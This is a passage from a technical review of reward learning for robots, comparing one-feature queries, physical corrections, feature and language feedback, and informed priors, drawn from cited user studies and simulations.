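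Choosing environments at random usually did worse than searching for them. The exception was the road task, where random movements in random environments did as well or better. Those movements didn't have to reach the goal, so they could differ in more ways.

In one study, 25 people each answered six queries per method in the table and road tasks. To be able to check the learned rewards, the researchers told participants which behaviour to prefer, such as keeping the robot away from electronics.

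| Median result | CRED | Random movements and environments | Variations on the current best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true reward, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true reward, roads | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

The differences between CRED and the other methods were statistically significant, except for its accuracy advantage over random movements in the table task. In this study, the queries the robot learned most from were also the ones people found easiest. One likely reason is that each path was the best one for some plausible set of preferences. A path that avoids the laptop is easier to interpret than a random movement that never reaches its goal.

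This is good evidence for changing the environment, but it doesn't show whether one-feature queries are better. Tung and colleagues selected queries for information gain and didn't report how many features differed in each. A designer could use the same search to find rooms in which two sensible paths differ in only one feature, at least approximately. The result would still depend on people caring about the same things in an imagined room as in their own. The search also takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to plan a new set of paths for every room it considers.

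## Has anyone shown that changing one feature at a time speeds learning?

One-feature queries provide less information, so they can speed up learning only if people answer them much more reliably or much faster. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues briefly suggested that penalizing complex queries "may have the associated benefit of making learning more efficient", citing a 2018 paper by Bajcsy and colleagues, *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*. That paper reported a benefit, but its participants pushed a robot arm and didn't answer comparison queries.

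The 2019 paper makes another claim about speed that is easy to confuse with this one. According to the abstract, the researchers' method produces easy questions and speeds up learning. These are advantages of choosing questions by information gain rather than volume removal. A question is easy in this sense if the person clearly prefers one option, however many features differ.

### How a robot learns from a push

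People who correct a robot by hand rarely change only what was wrong. For example, someone who pushes a robot arm down towards the table may also tilt the cup it is holding. The 2018 abstract, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley reprinted in *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), describes this problem. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) describe the method and how they tested it more fully in *Physical Interaction as Communication*.

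The robot starts with a planned path. When a person pushes the arm, the robot bends the path in the direction of the push, keeps both ends fixed, and assumes that the person wanted the bent path. It then calculates how the features changed:

Ψ = Φ(intended path) − Φ(planned path).

This has the same form as the feature difference in a comparison query. In effect, the person has said that the intended path is better than the planned one. The robot looks for weights that give the intended path the largest possible lead in reward, minus a penalty for moving far from its old estimate:

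w·Ψ − ‖w − w_old‖² / (2α).

The weights that maximise this are

w_new = w_old + αΨ,

where α controls how much the robot learns from one push. Losey and colleagues call this the all-at-once update, because it changes the weight of every feature that the push affected.

The one-at-a-time update finds the feature that changed the most, sets every other entry of Ψ to zero, then applies the same formula. It assumes the person meant to correct only one feature with that push. They can correct a different feature a moment later.

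Suppose someone wants the coffee robot to carry the cup lower. They push the arm down, but also tilt the cup slightly and pull the arm towards themselves. With α = 1, the two updates give these weights:

| Feature | Change from the push | Weight before | All at once | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height above the table | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Tilt of the cup | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
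| Distance to the laptop | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Distance to the person | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Both robots learn to carry the cup lower, but the one that updates all features at once also learns to give less weight to avoiding spills and collisions with the person. The person will have to correct both of these changes with more pushes.

The one-at-a-time rule fails when a push changes an unintended feature more than the intended one. If a person means only to lower the arm and lowers it by 0.2, but also tilts the cup by 0.3, the robot learns only from the tilt. Ideally, the robot would work out how its best path would shift if each weight changed, and see which shift the push most resembles. That takes too long while the arm is moving, so the researchers assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. This assumption is poor when features move together, as when the laptop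 and the person are on the same side of the table.

The interpretability cost also starts from the largest entry of Ψ, and it favours queries in which that entry far exceeds the next largest. A robot using the one-at-a-time rule could easily interpret such a difference. But Bıyık and colleagues didn't adopt the rule itself, and their robot still updates its beliefs about all the weights after each answer.

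### What the experiments on corrections found

Losey and colleagues first compared the two updates in a simulation in which the robot was a point moving in a plane. The simulated person wanted the robot to carry a cup closer to the table and didn't care how far it stayed from them. When this person made perfect corrections, the two updates worked equally well. In a noisier version, the person tended to pull the robot towards their own body by accident. They had to correct the one-at-a-time robot at about a third fewer timesteps than the all-at-once robot, an average of 3.56 compared with 5.24.

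This setup suits the one-at-a-time rule because only one weight was wrong at the start and the accidental pulls mostly affected a feature whose weight was already right. The robot therefore lost little useful information by ignoring the smaller change.

The researchers then asked 12 people to correct a real robot arm with seven joints. In one task, the robot carried a cup too high above the table. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The researchers showed participants the path to teach, and so knew the correct weights. Each person did both tasks with both updates.

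| Outcome | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and correct weights | No significant difference | One at a time better |
| Height of the final learned path | All at once better | One at a time better |
| Cup angle on the final learned path | One at a time better | One at a time better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one at a time | Fewer with one at a time |
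| Time and force spent on corrections | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The researchers also averaged the match between the learned and correct weights over the whole task, which is the closest they came to measuring learning speed. The robot that changed one feature at a time did better on this measure when two features were wrong, but not when only one was. This is evidence that the method can make learning from corrections more efficient.

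Changing one feature at a time didn't save the participants any measurable work, though. In another study in the same paper, 10 people corrected a robot that learned from their pushes and one that went back to its original plan after each push. Learning greatly reduced both the time and the force people spent on corrections. So these measures can detect a large saving, but the one-feature study had 12 people and could easily have missed a small one.

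The easier task's results are surprising because only one weight was wrong, as in the simulation, yet real people ended up with a less accurate height when they used the one-at-a-time robot. Perhaps their pushes sometimes changed the cup's angle more than its height, so the robot ignored the height change they intended. Losey and colleagues suggest that the one-at-a-time rule becomes more useful as the teaching task gets more complex. That seems plausible, but they tested only two or three features, all easy to understand.

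The researchers also told participants which update the robot was using, so that they wouldn't have to work it out during the task, but didn't tell them to teach in any particular way. People may push more carefully when they know that the robot will learn only one thing from each push, so some of the benefit could have come from better teaching. In the survey, participants thought that the one-at-a-time robot understood their corrections better and that they had to undo less, but they didn't feel significantly more successful at teaching it.

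### From corrections to comparisons

When a person corrects a robot by pushing it, some of the feature changes are accidental, so ignoring the small ones mostly removes noise. But in a comparison query, the robot creates both paths and knows exactly how they differ. Removing differences between the paths removes the chance to learn about those features.

The accidents in the simulation also tended to go in the same direction, towards the person's body, so more pushes wouldn't have averaged them out. A robot that designs its own queries can balance them so that the features don't keep changing together.

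The biggest difference is what the robot can learn about the size of a weight. People correct a robot until it behaves as they want. If it carries the cup too high, they push it down, and if it then goes too low, they can push it back up. The robot can therefore find the right weight for height from corrections that affect only height. With a perfect simulated person, the robot that learned about one feature at a time converged on the correct weights.

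One-feature comparisons work differently from one-at-a-time corrections, because error-free answers to them reveal only the sign of a feature's weight. One-feature queries could therefore be a slow way to learn even if one-at-a-time corrections worked perfectly.

Learning from corrections and learning from comparisons share the problem of crediting the right feature. But the correction experiments solved it by simplifying how the robot interpreted the person's input. The closest equivalent for comparisons is the method by Merker and colleagues, in which the robot assumes that the person considered only some of the features that differ. The correction experiments therefore support that method more directly than they support one-feature queries.

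### Did the 2019 experiments test the claim?

Bıyık and colleagues did not use the interpretability cost in their experiments on learning speed. They used it only in their simulations of when to stop asking questions, where they reported net value.

Net value is a poor measure of learning speed because it can rise when the robot learns nothing. The paper also has no plot comparing the alignment scores of robots that did and didn't use the cost, so we can't tell from its results which learned faster.

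The simulated users were also unsuitable for this test because extra features didn't confuse them. Researchers could program simulated users to make more mistakes as more features differ, but the result would then depend on the error rates they chose. Measuring the size of the effect requires data from real people.

The 2019 user studies tested real people, but they compared information gain with volume removal, and the description of the studies doesn't mention the interpretability cost. People rated the information-gain queries as easier, but that result can't be credited to the interpretability cost.

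A direct test wouldn't be hard to run. Participants could answer two sets of queries from the same pool, one chosen by information gain alone and the other with a penalty for complexity. Telling participants what to prefer, as Tung and colleagues did in their 2026 study, would let researchers calculate the alignment score after every answer. Researchers should also record how long each answer takes, because a robot that needs more queries may still learn faster if people answer each one quickly.

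Such a study would show whether the penalty is useful, but not necessarily why. The penalised queries might also have larger reward gaps or more visible differences. To isolate the effect of complexity, researchers would need some pairs that have similar reward gaps but differ in one, two or four features.

### Evidence from recommender systems

Research on online shopping provides some evidence that changing several features at once can be faster. A conversational recommender shows the user a product, and the user says how the next one should differ. The program then removes the products that don't fit and shows a new one. A request about one feature, such as "cheaper", is called a unit critique, and a request about several, such as "cheaper, with more memory", is called a compound critique.

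In *Dynamic Critiquing* (2004), Reilly, McCarthy and colleagues tested compound critiques on a catalogue of 120 computers with eight features. At each step, their program compared the remaining computers with the one on screen and looked for combinations of differences that at least a quarter of the remaining computers shared. It then offered five of these alongside the usual unit critiques.

| Compound critiques offered | Average features in each | Average steps to reach the target |
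|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.89 |
| The five that fit the most computers | 2.1 | 5.68 |
| The five that fit the fewest computers | Up to 3.7 | 3.8 |

The critiques that matched few computers helped most because they ruled out the most alternatives. Suppose half of the 120 computers are cheaper than the one on screen and half have more memory. Asking for a cheaper one leaves 60. Asking for a cheaper one with more memory leaves 30 if price and memory are unrelated, and fewer if memory costs extra.

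But these users were also simulated. They always chose a critique that fitted the computer they were looking for and never misread one. The results therefore reflect the extra information in compound critiques but not the extra effort of reading them. Reilly and colleagues were confident that shorter sessions would outweigh this effort, but acknowledged that checking this would require a study with real users. By their figures, the best version would save time only if each step took less than about 1.55 times as long as a step with unit critiques alone.

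Real users seem to have benefited even more in a later trial. Chen and Pu's *Experiments on the Preference-Based Organization Interface in Recommender Systems* reports that in a 2005 trial by McCarthy and colleagues, sessions averaged 29 steps with unit critiques and 6 when people actively selected compound ones. That is a 79 percent reduction, compared with 36 percent for simulated users who never made mistakes. The trial may have used a different catalogue. The people who chose compound critiques may also have had a clearer idea of what they wanted, or may have seen suggestions that happened to suit them, so I would expect a smaller effect with random assignment.

 

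People were less enthusiastic about compound critiques in a 2007 trial by Reilly, Zhang and colleagues, *A Comparison of Two Compound Critiquing Systems*. Each of 83 people used two systems to find a laptop they would be willing to buy from a catalogue of more than 400. The systems generated compound critiques in different ways, and both also offered unit critiques. Most sessions included at least one compound critique, but people chose them in only 18 to 23 percent of steps. On average, participants agreed that compound critiques were easy to understand, but leaned towards agreeing that unit critiques were better for searching. Neither system offered unit critiques alone, so the trial can't show whether compound critiques shortened sessions.

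How well a critique matches what the person wants may matter more than how many features it includes. Chen and Pu (2006), in *Evaluating Critiquing-Based Recommender Agents*, found that people made more accurate decisions with less mental effort when they created their own critiques than when a system suggested compound ones. In Chen and Pu's later study of 44 people, participants needed less time and effort when the system based its suggestions on their preferences than when it ignored them.

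These results don't transfer directly to comparison queries. Someone who asks for a cheaper computer with more memory has said that both changes are welcome, whereas someone who picks such a computer over another may care about only one of the two, and the program has to infer which. A recommender also needs to find just one good product, which it can often do without learning exact weights.

Still, the shopping research points to a weakness of one-feature questions that may also apply to robots. Chen and Pu describe a shopper who keeps asking for something cheaper, reaches an acceptable price, and then discovers that the processor is too slow. The shopper has to go back, because the unit critiques didn't show that price and processor speed were linked. A compound critique such as "cheaper, but with a slower processor" shows the trade-off in advance. Similarly, someone who only sees pairs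 of paths that differ in laptop distance may never find out that, on this table, the robot can give the laptop more room only by moving closer to the person.

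## Is it better to ask people about the features themselves?

A robot can show a person two paths that differ in several features, let them choose, and then ask which difference drove the choice. The robot doesn't have to remove the other differences, so the comparison keeps all its information. But the person has to answer a second question, so a method that needs fewer queries doesn't necessarily save them any work.

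### Which feature mattered most?

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, used this approach to teach a simulated car how a person wants it to drive. The person watches two drives and picks the one they prefer. They then answer a feature query by naming which of the seven features in the car's reward, such as its speed or its distance to other cars, was most responsible for their choice.

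The model behind this assumes that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the reward gap, in either direction:

P(the person names feature k) = exp(β|w_k Ψ_k|) / Σ_j exp(β|w_j Ψ_j|),

where a higher β means that people name the right feature more reliably. (The paper's main formula uses signed weights, which works only if the person wants more of every feature. Its formula for estimating β uses absolute values, as here.) To combine the two answers, the robot multiplies their probabilities.

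In the original coffee query, Ψ = (0, 0, 2, −2), the laptop contributes 1.4 to the reward gap under Weights 1 and the distance to the person contributes 0.2. With β = 2.5, the value the researchers assumed for realistic users, someone with Weights 1 names the laptop 90 percent of the time, and someone with Weights 2 names it 4 percent of the time. If the person picks A and names the laptop, the probability of Weights 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.985, compared with 0.77 from the comparison alone.

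The two answers complement each other because the choice shows the direction of a preference and the named feature shows which contribution is larger. Error-free answers to one-feature queries can never reveal which contribution is larger. The feature answer can be useful even when the choice is obvious. Take the two people with weights (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and a pair of paths with Ψ = (5, 5). Both people pick A more than 99.9 percent of the time, so their choices don't distinguish them. But the first person names the first feature 92 percent of the time and the second person names it 8 percent of the time, so the feature answer provides about 0.6 bits of information. A robot could therefore learn the relative sizes of weights without asking people to trade features off against each other, which Shubatt and Yang found is hard for people. However, naming the larger of two benefits also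 takes some weighing, and nobody has measured how much easier it is.

Basu and colleagues estimated how reliable people are from a pilot with a few users. They were surprised to find that the consistency of the comparisons was 5.65 with accompanying feature queries and 1.6 without them. One possible reason is that the selection rule favoured pairs that differed in very few features, because these made the feature answer more useful. So a method designed to enrich multi-feature comparisons ended up close to one-feature queries, even though it had no penalty for complexity. These pairs also had smaller differences overall, so the higher consistency value doesn't necessarily mean that people made fewer mistakes.

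The main simulations used 20 sets of true weights and up to 40 queries. Adding feature queries significantly improved all four measures of accuracy, both for simulated users who never erred and for users who erred at realistic rates. For the users who erred, the researchers assumed that feature queries also make comparisons more consistent, as in the pilot, so part of the advantage came from that assumption.

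They also let simulated users answer "I don't know" to the feature query. For one set of weights, this raised the learned probability of the true weights after 40 queries from 0.012 to 0.016. But when the robot also used a model to predict these answers while choosing queries, the probability fell to 0.003. The researchers suspect that their volume-removal rule for choosing queries works badly with this model. The model is also crude, because it predicts "I don't know" only when all the features contribute about equally. Someone who cares equally about the laptop and their own space would struggle to choose between them in the coffee query, but the model predicts that they will name one because height and tilt contribute nothing.

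In the lab study, 10 people answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons with feature queries. They then compared the two resulting versions of the car in 10 new driving situations, and chose the one trained with feature queries 74 percent of the time. On seven-point scales, they rated feature queries an average of 5.8 for usefulness, 5.9 for making the car's workings more transparent and 6.3 for helping them compare the drives. The questionnaire also asked whether the feature queries were annoying, but the paper gives only an overall average of 6.0 for the experience questions. Participants agreed that the queries would help the car learn, even though they meant extra work.

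The study didn't count that work. Each method had 20 queries, but one car received up to 40 answers, and the paper doesn't report how long they took. In the coffee example, the two answers together provide 0.74 bits, compared with 0.22 for the comparison alone, so the feature query is worth asking unless it makes the whole query more than 3.4 times as long. The feature query probably adds much less time than that, since most of the time goes to watching the two videos. If people named features less reliably, with β = 1, the total would be 0.33 bits and the limit would fall to about 1.5 times as long.

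### Setting one weight at a time

A designer can also answer questions about the weights directly. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) starts from the problem that a reward that works in one environment may fail in another. In its example, a traveller would pay $5 extra to avoid a stopover and $3 extra to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the weights on price and stopovers until her shopping program picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop. She never sets a weight for overnight flights because the program hasn't yet picked one by mistake, but it does so on the next set of flights.

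Her favourite flight doesn't show how she ranks the others, so the researchers' method asks about those. It could offer her two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. One would pick a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. If she chooses the second, the program learns that she wants a substantial penalty for overnight flights.

Reward functions that differ in many weights are hard to compare for the same reason that paths with conflicting features are. Mindermann and colleagues therefore developed a second kind of question, in which the program fixes most of the weights and the designer sets the rest. For the coffee robot, the program might fix the weights on height, tilt and distance to the person, and let the designer adjust the laptop weight with a slider while watching the path change.

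Like a one-feature query, this question is about a single feature, but the answer shows the size of a weight as well as its sign. A designer with Weights 1 would move the slider to about 0.7 if the other, fixed weights are right. If they are wrong, the best setting partly compensates for them. The program therefore treats the answer as the setting that produces the best behaviour given the fixed weights, not as the designer's true weight. It allowed nine positions for a single slider when it searched for good questions, so an answer can carry up to 3.2 bits, compared with one bit for a choice between two paths.

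The researchers tested the method on simulated designers in two tasks: choosing among 100 flights described by 20 features, and moving around a grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. After each of 20 questions, they measured how much true reward the program lost in environments it hadn't seen. Even questions with only one free weight were effective, and they worked best when the program chose both which weight to free and what values to give the others.

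This is promising, but the experiments didn't include comparisons between paths, so they don't show how many comparison queries the method would replace. They also didn't measure the designer's effort. Someone who tries five slider positions and watches the path for each watches five paths, as many as in two and a half comparisons. The researchers wanted to run user studies to find out how accurately real designers answer.

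### What silence about a feature implies

People leave things out when they explain a choice, and Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) use these omissions as evidence in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*. If a person says they prefer one mushroom because of its colour and shape, the learner infers that weight didn't matter to them.

Their method collects two kinds of information in addition to the overall choice. The person says which option is better on individual features, such as whether they prefer the size of mushroom A or B. These answers reveal the direction of each preference, as one-feature queries would, without requiring options that differ in only one feature. The learner then fits a reward to the overall choices and the feature choices, with equal weight on each.

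The person also describes in words which features mattered. The learner swaps the values of the unmentioned features between the two options and assumes that the choice would stay the same. Suppose someone compares two coffee paths with feature difference Ψ = (1, −1, 2, −2), picks A and mentions only the laptop. Swapping height, tilt and distance to the person in every combination produces seven more comparisons, all with A as the answer. The average feature difference across all eight is (0, 0, 2, 0). The swaps therefore turn a four-feature query into something close to a one-feature query after the person has answered it.

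But the seven new answers are reliable only if the features a person doesn't mention don't matter to them. Someone with Weights 1 cares about height and tilt, but might not mention them because A is higher but tilts less, and the two effects cancel. In one of the swapped comparisons, A is worse on both. The reward gap is then only 0.2, so this person would pick A just 55 percent of the time, but the learner records A as their answer. A single omission can therefore give the learner several wrong answers. *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia* notes that people may also ignore a feature without realising it. They may then fail to mention it for this pair, but care about it when they notice it in the next. Peng and colleagues reduce this risk by swapping only the values in the pair that the person saw, without assuming that the feature never matters.

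In simulations with mushrooms, which had six features with three possible values each, the full method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than competing methods. Feature choices and swapping each helped on their own. The advantage was greatest when only one feature mattered, as we would expect, because the assumption that unmentioned features don't matter was then correct for the other five.

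A second test used descriptions of flight preferences written by real people. Some were messy, such as a request for "the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 converted each description into a list of relevant features. The method again needed fewer comparisons than one that learned from choices alone, although a program, rather than people, made the choices.

The researchers also recruited 36 people and divided them equally among three kinds of query. The first group only compared mushrooms, the second also answered questions about features, and the third also described those features in words. Everyone answered 30 queries, and the full method again learned best. The researchers recorded the total time, so this is one of the few studies to check the extra effort. The second group took significantly longer and was more frustrated than the first. The third group showed neither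 difference.

That is surprising, because descriptions should add work. With 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate increase in time. It also plotted accuracy against the number of comparisons rather than minutes, so it doesn't show how much time the method saves overall.

A more basic limit of the study is that participants received a written reward function and learned to calculate each mushroom's score from it. The study therefore shows that people can communicate reasons they were given, but not that they know the reasons for their own preferences.

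### Saying what should change

With comparative language feedback, a person watches only one path and says how to improve it, for example telling the robot to move faster. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) introduced this method for reward learning. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes it in more detail and adds a way to choose which path to show.

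Before meeting the user, the robot learns from pairs of paths, each with a phrase describing how the second path differs from the first. It represents paths and phrases as lists of numbers in the same space, so that adding the numbers for "move faster" to those for a path gives the representation of a faster path. If a user then asks for more speed, the robot learns that an imagined faster path is better than the one it showed. Correcting the robot with words instead of a push makes the user less likely to change something else by accident.

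The robot also learns from what the user could have said but didn't. Someone who asks it to stay farther from the stove probably cares more about that improvement than about extra speed. So the robot treats the path with the requested change as better than paths with other changes. In simulations, the robot learned best when it used both inferences.

This resembles Peng and colleagues' inference from silence, except that here a user may care a great deal about personal space and not mention it because the path already leaves them plenty. A robot using a linear reward would wrongly conclude that personal space has a low weight. Hirota and colleagues use a neural network for the reward, which can in principle learn that the value of more space depends on the current path.

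Ten people tested the method with a real robot arm that reached for a spoon above a stove while avoiding a pan. Each person gave 20 language responses and answered 20 comparisons, in separate sessions.

| Outcome | Language | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Paths to watch per query | 1 | 2 |
| Called it time-efficient | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Called it adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Called it convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

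Language queries took 11.3 percent less time each, including typing, and their average survey score was 23.9 percent higher. People also gave higher ratings to the behaviour the robot learned during the session, and the difference was statistically significant. Since both methods used 20 queries and language queries were quicker, the extra effort of writing can't cancel out the advantage.

The comparison method was a weak competitor, however, because the robot picked its pairs of paths at random instead of by information gain. The time saved also doesn't account for preparation, for which the researchers collected 321 robot paths and wrote hundreds of phrases about three hand-defined features. Nearly every phrase described a change in one feature, so the study didn't test whether the robot could handle a request to change several at once.

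In the newest results, selecting each path by information gain made learning from language even faster in simulations. In another study with 10 people, this raised the average survey score by 8.3 percent, but the improvement in the ratings of the learned behaviour wasn't statistically significant. The robot had only 32 paths to choose from, so 20 random choices already covered much of the range.

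Users could also say more in each message. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn free-form remarks into answers to many comparisons the person never saw. For instance, a remark that a car must be light unless this makes it less safe could settle dozens of comparisons between designs. The method did better than methods based on comparisons, especially when feedback was scarce. But writing a message takes longer than answering a comparison, so a method that learns more per message may not learn more per minute of the user's time.

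*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) offers a fairer way to compare methods, based on the time people spend. The researchers gave 388 people five minutes each and measured how quickly a program's predictions of their judgements improved. Some people answered a language model's questions, such as what hobbies they enjoy and why, while others labelled examples or wrote a description of what they wanted. The questions often produced better predictions in the same time, and people reported that answering them took no more mental effort. The study didn't include choices between two options, but researchers could use the same design to test feature queries against plain comparisons.

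### Features without names

All of this depends on the robot using features that people can name. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs features that someone can explain to users. A neural network may score a movement using thousands of numbers that have no everyday meaning. If what the person cares about isn't on the robot's list of features, any feature they pick from it will be wrong. Peng and colleagues add that some preferences don't break down into features at all. Someone may prefer a football to a basketball without a view on size or bounciness.

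Questions about features can be simpler than the reward they are used to learn. Mindermann and colleagues asked simulated designers only about linear weights, but used the answers to learn a reward with hundreds of interactions between features. This worked because the program learned from the behaviour that each setting of the weights produced, so it could fit the designer's choices with a more complicated reward than the one in the question.

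Another option is to let people explain their preferences in their own words. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* pairs each preference with a stated reason and needs no list of features. A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space that represents the robot's movements. The method splits each movement into a part along that direction and a part unrelated to it, then trains the reward so that the first part explains the preference.

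The researchers tested this on robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube in each task always had the same colour, which risked causal confusion between size and colour. They then swapped the colours. In the picking task, a reward learned from comparisons alone predicted 54 percent of the preferences correctly, little better than guessing. Learning a second task alongside it raised this to 60 percent, and adding reasons raised it to 82 percent. An adapted version of Peng and colleagues' method reached 62 percent. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, the new method still reached 78 percent, so a robot may not need to ask for a reason every time.

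The benefit was less consistent when the robot learned four tasks together. Reasons then raised accuracy in the picking task from 71 to 77 percent but lowered it in a pulling task from 91 to 86 percent. More importantly, a program supplied every reason. In the cube tasks, the reason was always correct and was always that the cube was larger. The researchers acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to collect.

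For some kinds of option, such as text, a program may be able to discover useful features. But the person would still have to recognise the feature that mattered to them.

### Do people know why they chose?

People often give reasons that can't have caused their choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position, and they explained their choices by differences in quality that didn't exist.

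Wu ran a related test with 50 people who compared chatbot answers. After some choices, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had selected it, and asked them to explain why. Participants failed to notice 91 percent of these swaps. One had picked the fuller explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but after the swap praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

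This is a serious problem for any method that treats stated reasons as facts, but the test was harder for people than a feature query. Wu's participants saw only one answer while they wrote their explanations, under a misleading heading. Basu and colleagues asked people about the two drives they had just compared, and didn't misrepresent their choice. Some of Wu's participants also gave reasons that matched their original choice even though they hadn't reported the swap, so the explanations weren't always invented.

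A robot can also treat a person's stated reason as uncertain evidence. When Basu and colleagues made simulated users worse at naming features than the robot expected, accuracy fell towards the level of plain comparisons but not below it. Those errors followed the model of user error, but real people may consistently name the feature that is easiest to see or sounds most sensible. If someone dislikes having the arm near them but always says they chose a path to protect the laptop, more feature queries would only strengthen the robot's mistake.

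The robot can catch some of these errors by checking the reason against the choice. If someone picks coffee path A and says they based the choice on the arm's distance from them, the two answers conflict, unless they want the arm closer. Basu and colleagues considered a model that accounts for this, but chose to treat the answers as independent so that a person could still name the right feature after picking the wrong path. A designer could instead have the robot repeat the query, or tell the person beforehand which feature to consider, as Merker and colleagues propose.

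The best check is whether the reasons help predict later choices. A reason can do this even if it doesn't describe the real mental cause of a choice. Asking people whether the questions captured their preferences is less reliable. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024), users felt that a language model's pairwise questions had covered their preferences well, but became much less satisfied after seeing the test examples. The 74 percent preference for the car that learned from feature queries is therefore better evidence than the high ratings for usefulness and transparency, although it comes from only 10 people.

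## Does it help to explain the question, or to show what has been learned?

In a feature query, people give a reason after they choose. A robot can also tell them beforehand, in just one sentence, what the query is meant to teach it. In October 2026, Merker and colleagues tested this on robots that start from demonstrations, and combined it with a method for directing comparison queries at what the demonstrations missed.

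### Finding what the demonstrations missed

Someone who demonstrates how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup level and clear of the laptop, and forget about the person sitting nearby. Some of their demonstrations then pass close to that person and others don't. A robot that learns from these demonstrations will infer that distance from the person doesn't matter, when the demonstrator wasn't thinking about it.

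The robot can look for such gaps by measuring how much each feature varies. In their earlier work on demonstrations, Merker and colleagues reasoned that a feature people attend to should vary little from one demonstration to the next. Their robot compares each feature's spread with its spread in simulated demonstrations, some of which pursue the feature and some of which ignore it. It needs this comparison because a spread that is ordinary for one feature may be unusual for another. The robot still can't tell from a wide spread whether the person neglected the feature or doesn't care about it, so it has to ask.

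In the October work, a language model, GPT-5.2, picks out the features that don't matter. For each feature, it answers ten times whether a typical person would consider that feature necessary for the task. If most answers are no, the robot treats the feature as irrelevant. The robot then has three groups of features and starts with a different belief about each.

| Group | Example | Belief before the first query |
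|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Distance to the laptop | Whatever the demonstrations showed |
| Poorly taught | Distance to the person | No weight is favoured over another |
| Irrelevant | Distance to the apple | The weight is close to zero |

Merker and colleagues call this starting belief the informed prior. To build it, the robot summarises what it learned from the demonstrations as a bell-shaped distribution over the weights, with a mean and a precision. It keeps the mean and precision for well-taught features and sets both to zero for poorly taught ones. For an irrelevant feature, it sets the mean to zero and makes the precision higher the more often the language model voted to exclude that feature.

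Deleting a wrong belief helps because correcting it takes many answers. Suppose a person's true weight on their own space is 0.5, but after the demonstrations the robot gives a 90 percent probability to a weight of 0 and only 10 percent to 0.5. The robot then shows the person pairs of paths that are identical except that one stays 3 units farther from them. This person picks the farther path 82 percent of the time, while someone with a weight of 0 would pick it 50 percent of the time. On average, the robot needs about 10 answers to consider the two weights equally likely, which is where the informed prior starts.

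A robot that selects queries by information gain is also more likely to ask about the neglected feature, without needing an extra rule. The same pair of paths provides 0.03 bits under the mistaken belief and 0.08 bits when the two weights are equally likely.

### How much the informed prior gained in simulation

Merker and colleagues simulated the coffee task and another in which the arm carries a sharp utensil past a stove, a person and an overhead rack. The simulated demonstrator gave 10 demonstrations while ignoring one or two of the four features that mattered, for a total of 20 combinations of ignored features across the two tasks. The researchers scored each method by the average true reward of the 20 test paths that its learned weights ranked highest, scaled by the range of rewards in the test set.

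Averaged over all combinations, the informed prior beat standard active learning by 13.0 percent after five queries and 11.3 percent after ten. In standard active learning, the robot also chose queries by information gain, but it used the uncorrected belief. The gain of up to 30.8 percent highlighted in the abstract comes from a single combination after four queries, in which the task involved a utensil and the demonstrator ignored both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. The averages are a better guide to what a designer could expect.

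Correcting only the irrelevant features helped less. A robot with the informed prior also did better than one that aimed its queries at the poorly taught features but kept its mistaken belief about them. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from discarding misleading evidence, and not only from asking about the right features. But if the robot wrongly labels a feature as poorly taught, it discards a correct weight and has to learn it again from queries.

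The researchers also tested the learned rewards on a real robot arm carrying a knife around a kitchen with a cat in it. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the robot still carried the knife much closer to the cat after ten standard queries than it did with the informed prior. Even random queries worked about as well as the informed prior when the demonstrations had neglected the direction of the blade, because the available paths varied widely in direction and useful comparisons were easy to find.

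### Why attending to one feature can backfire

The explanation names the poorly taught feature, says that the robot is uncertain about it, and asks the person to focus on it when comparing the paths. The robot also puts the reliability numbers described earlier into its model of the answer:

P(the person picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ β_k w_k Ψ_k)),

where β_k is the attention that the person gives to feature k. Every feature has the same value without an explanation, and all but the named one drop to zero with it. If the person cooperates, a multi-feature query turns into a one-feature query, even though the paths still differ in other ways.

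In the simulations, these explanations didn't reliably help. When the demonstrator had neglected two features, adding explanations to the informed prior made little difference. When the demonstrator had neglected only one, the reward peaked after a few queries and then declined. When the robot used explanations without the informed prior, its learning levelled off below the level it reached without them.

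The decline happens because the weight vector has a maximum length, so a larger weight on one feature limits how large the others can be. Suppose all four coffee features have a true weight of 0.5 or −0.5, and the demonstrations taught the robot about every feature except distance to the person.

| Learned weight on distance to the person | Size of each other weight | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
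| 0 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
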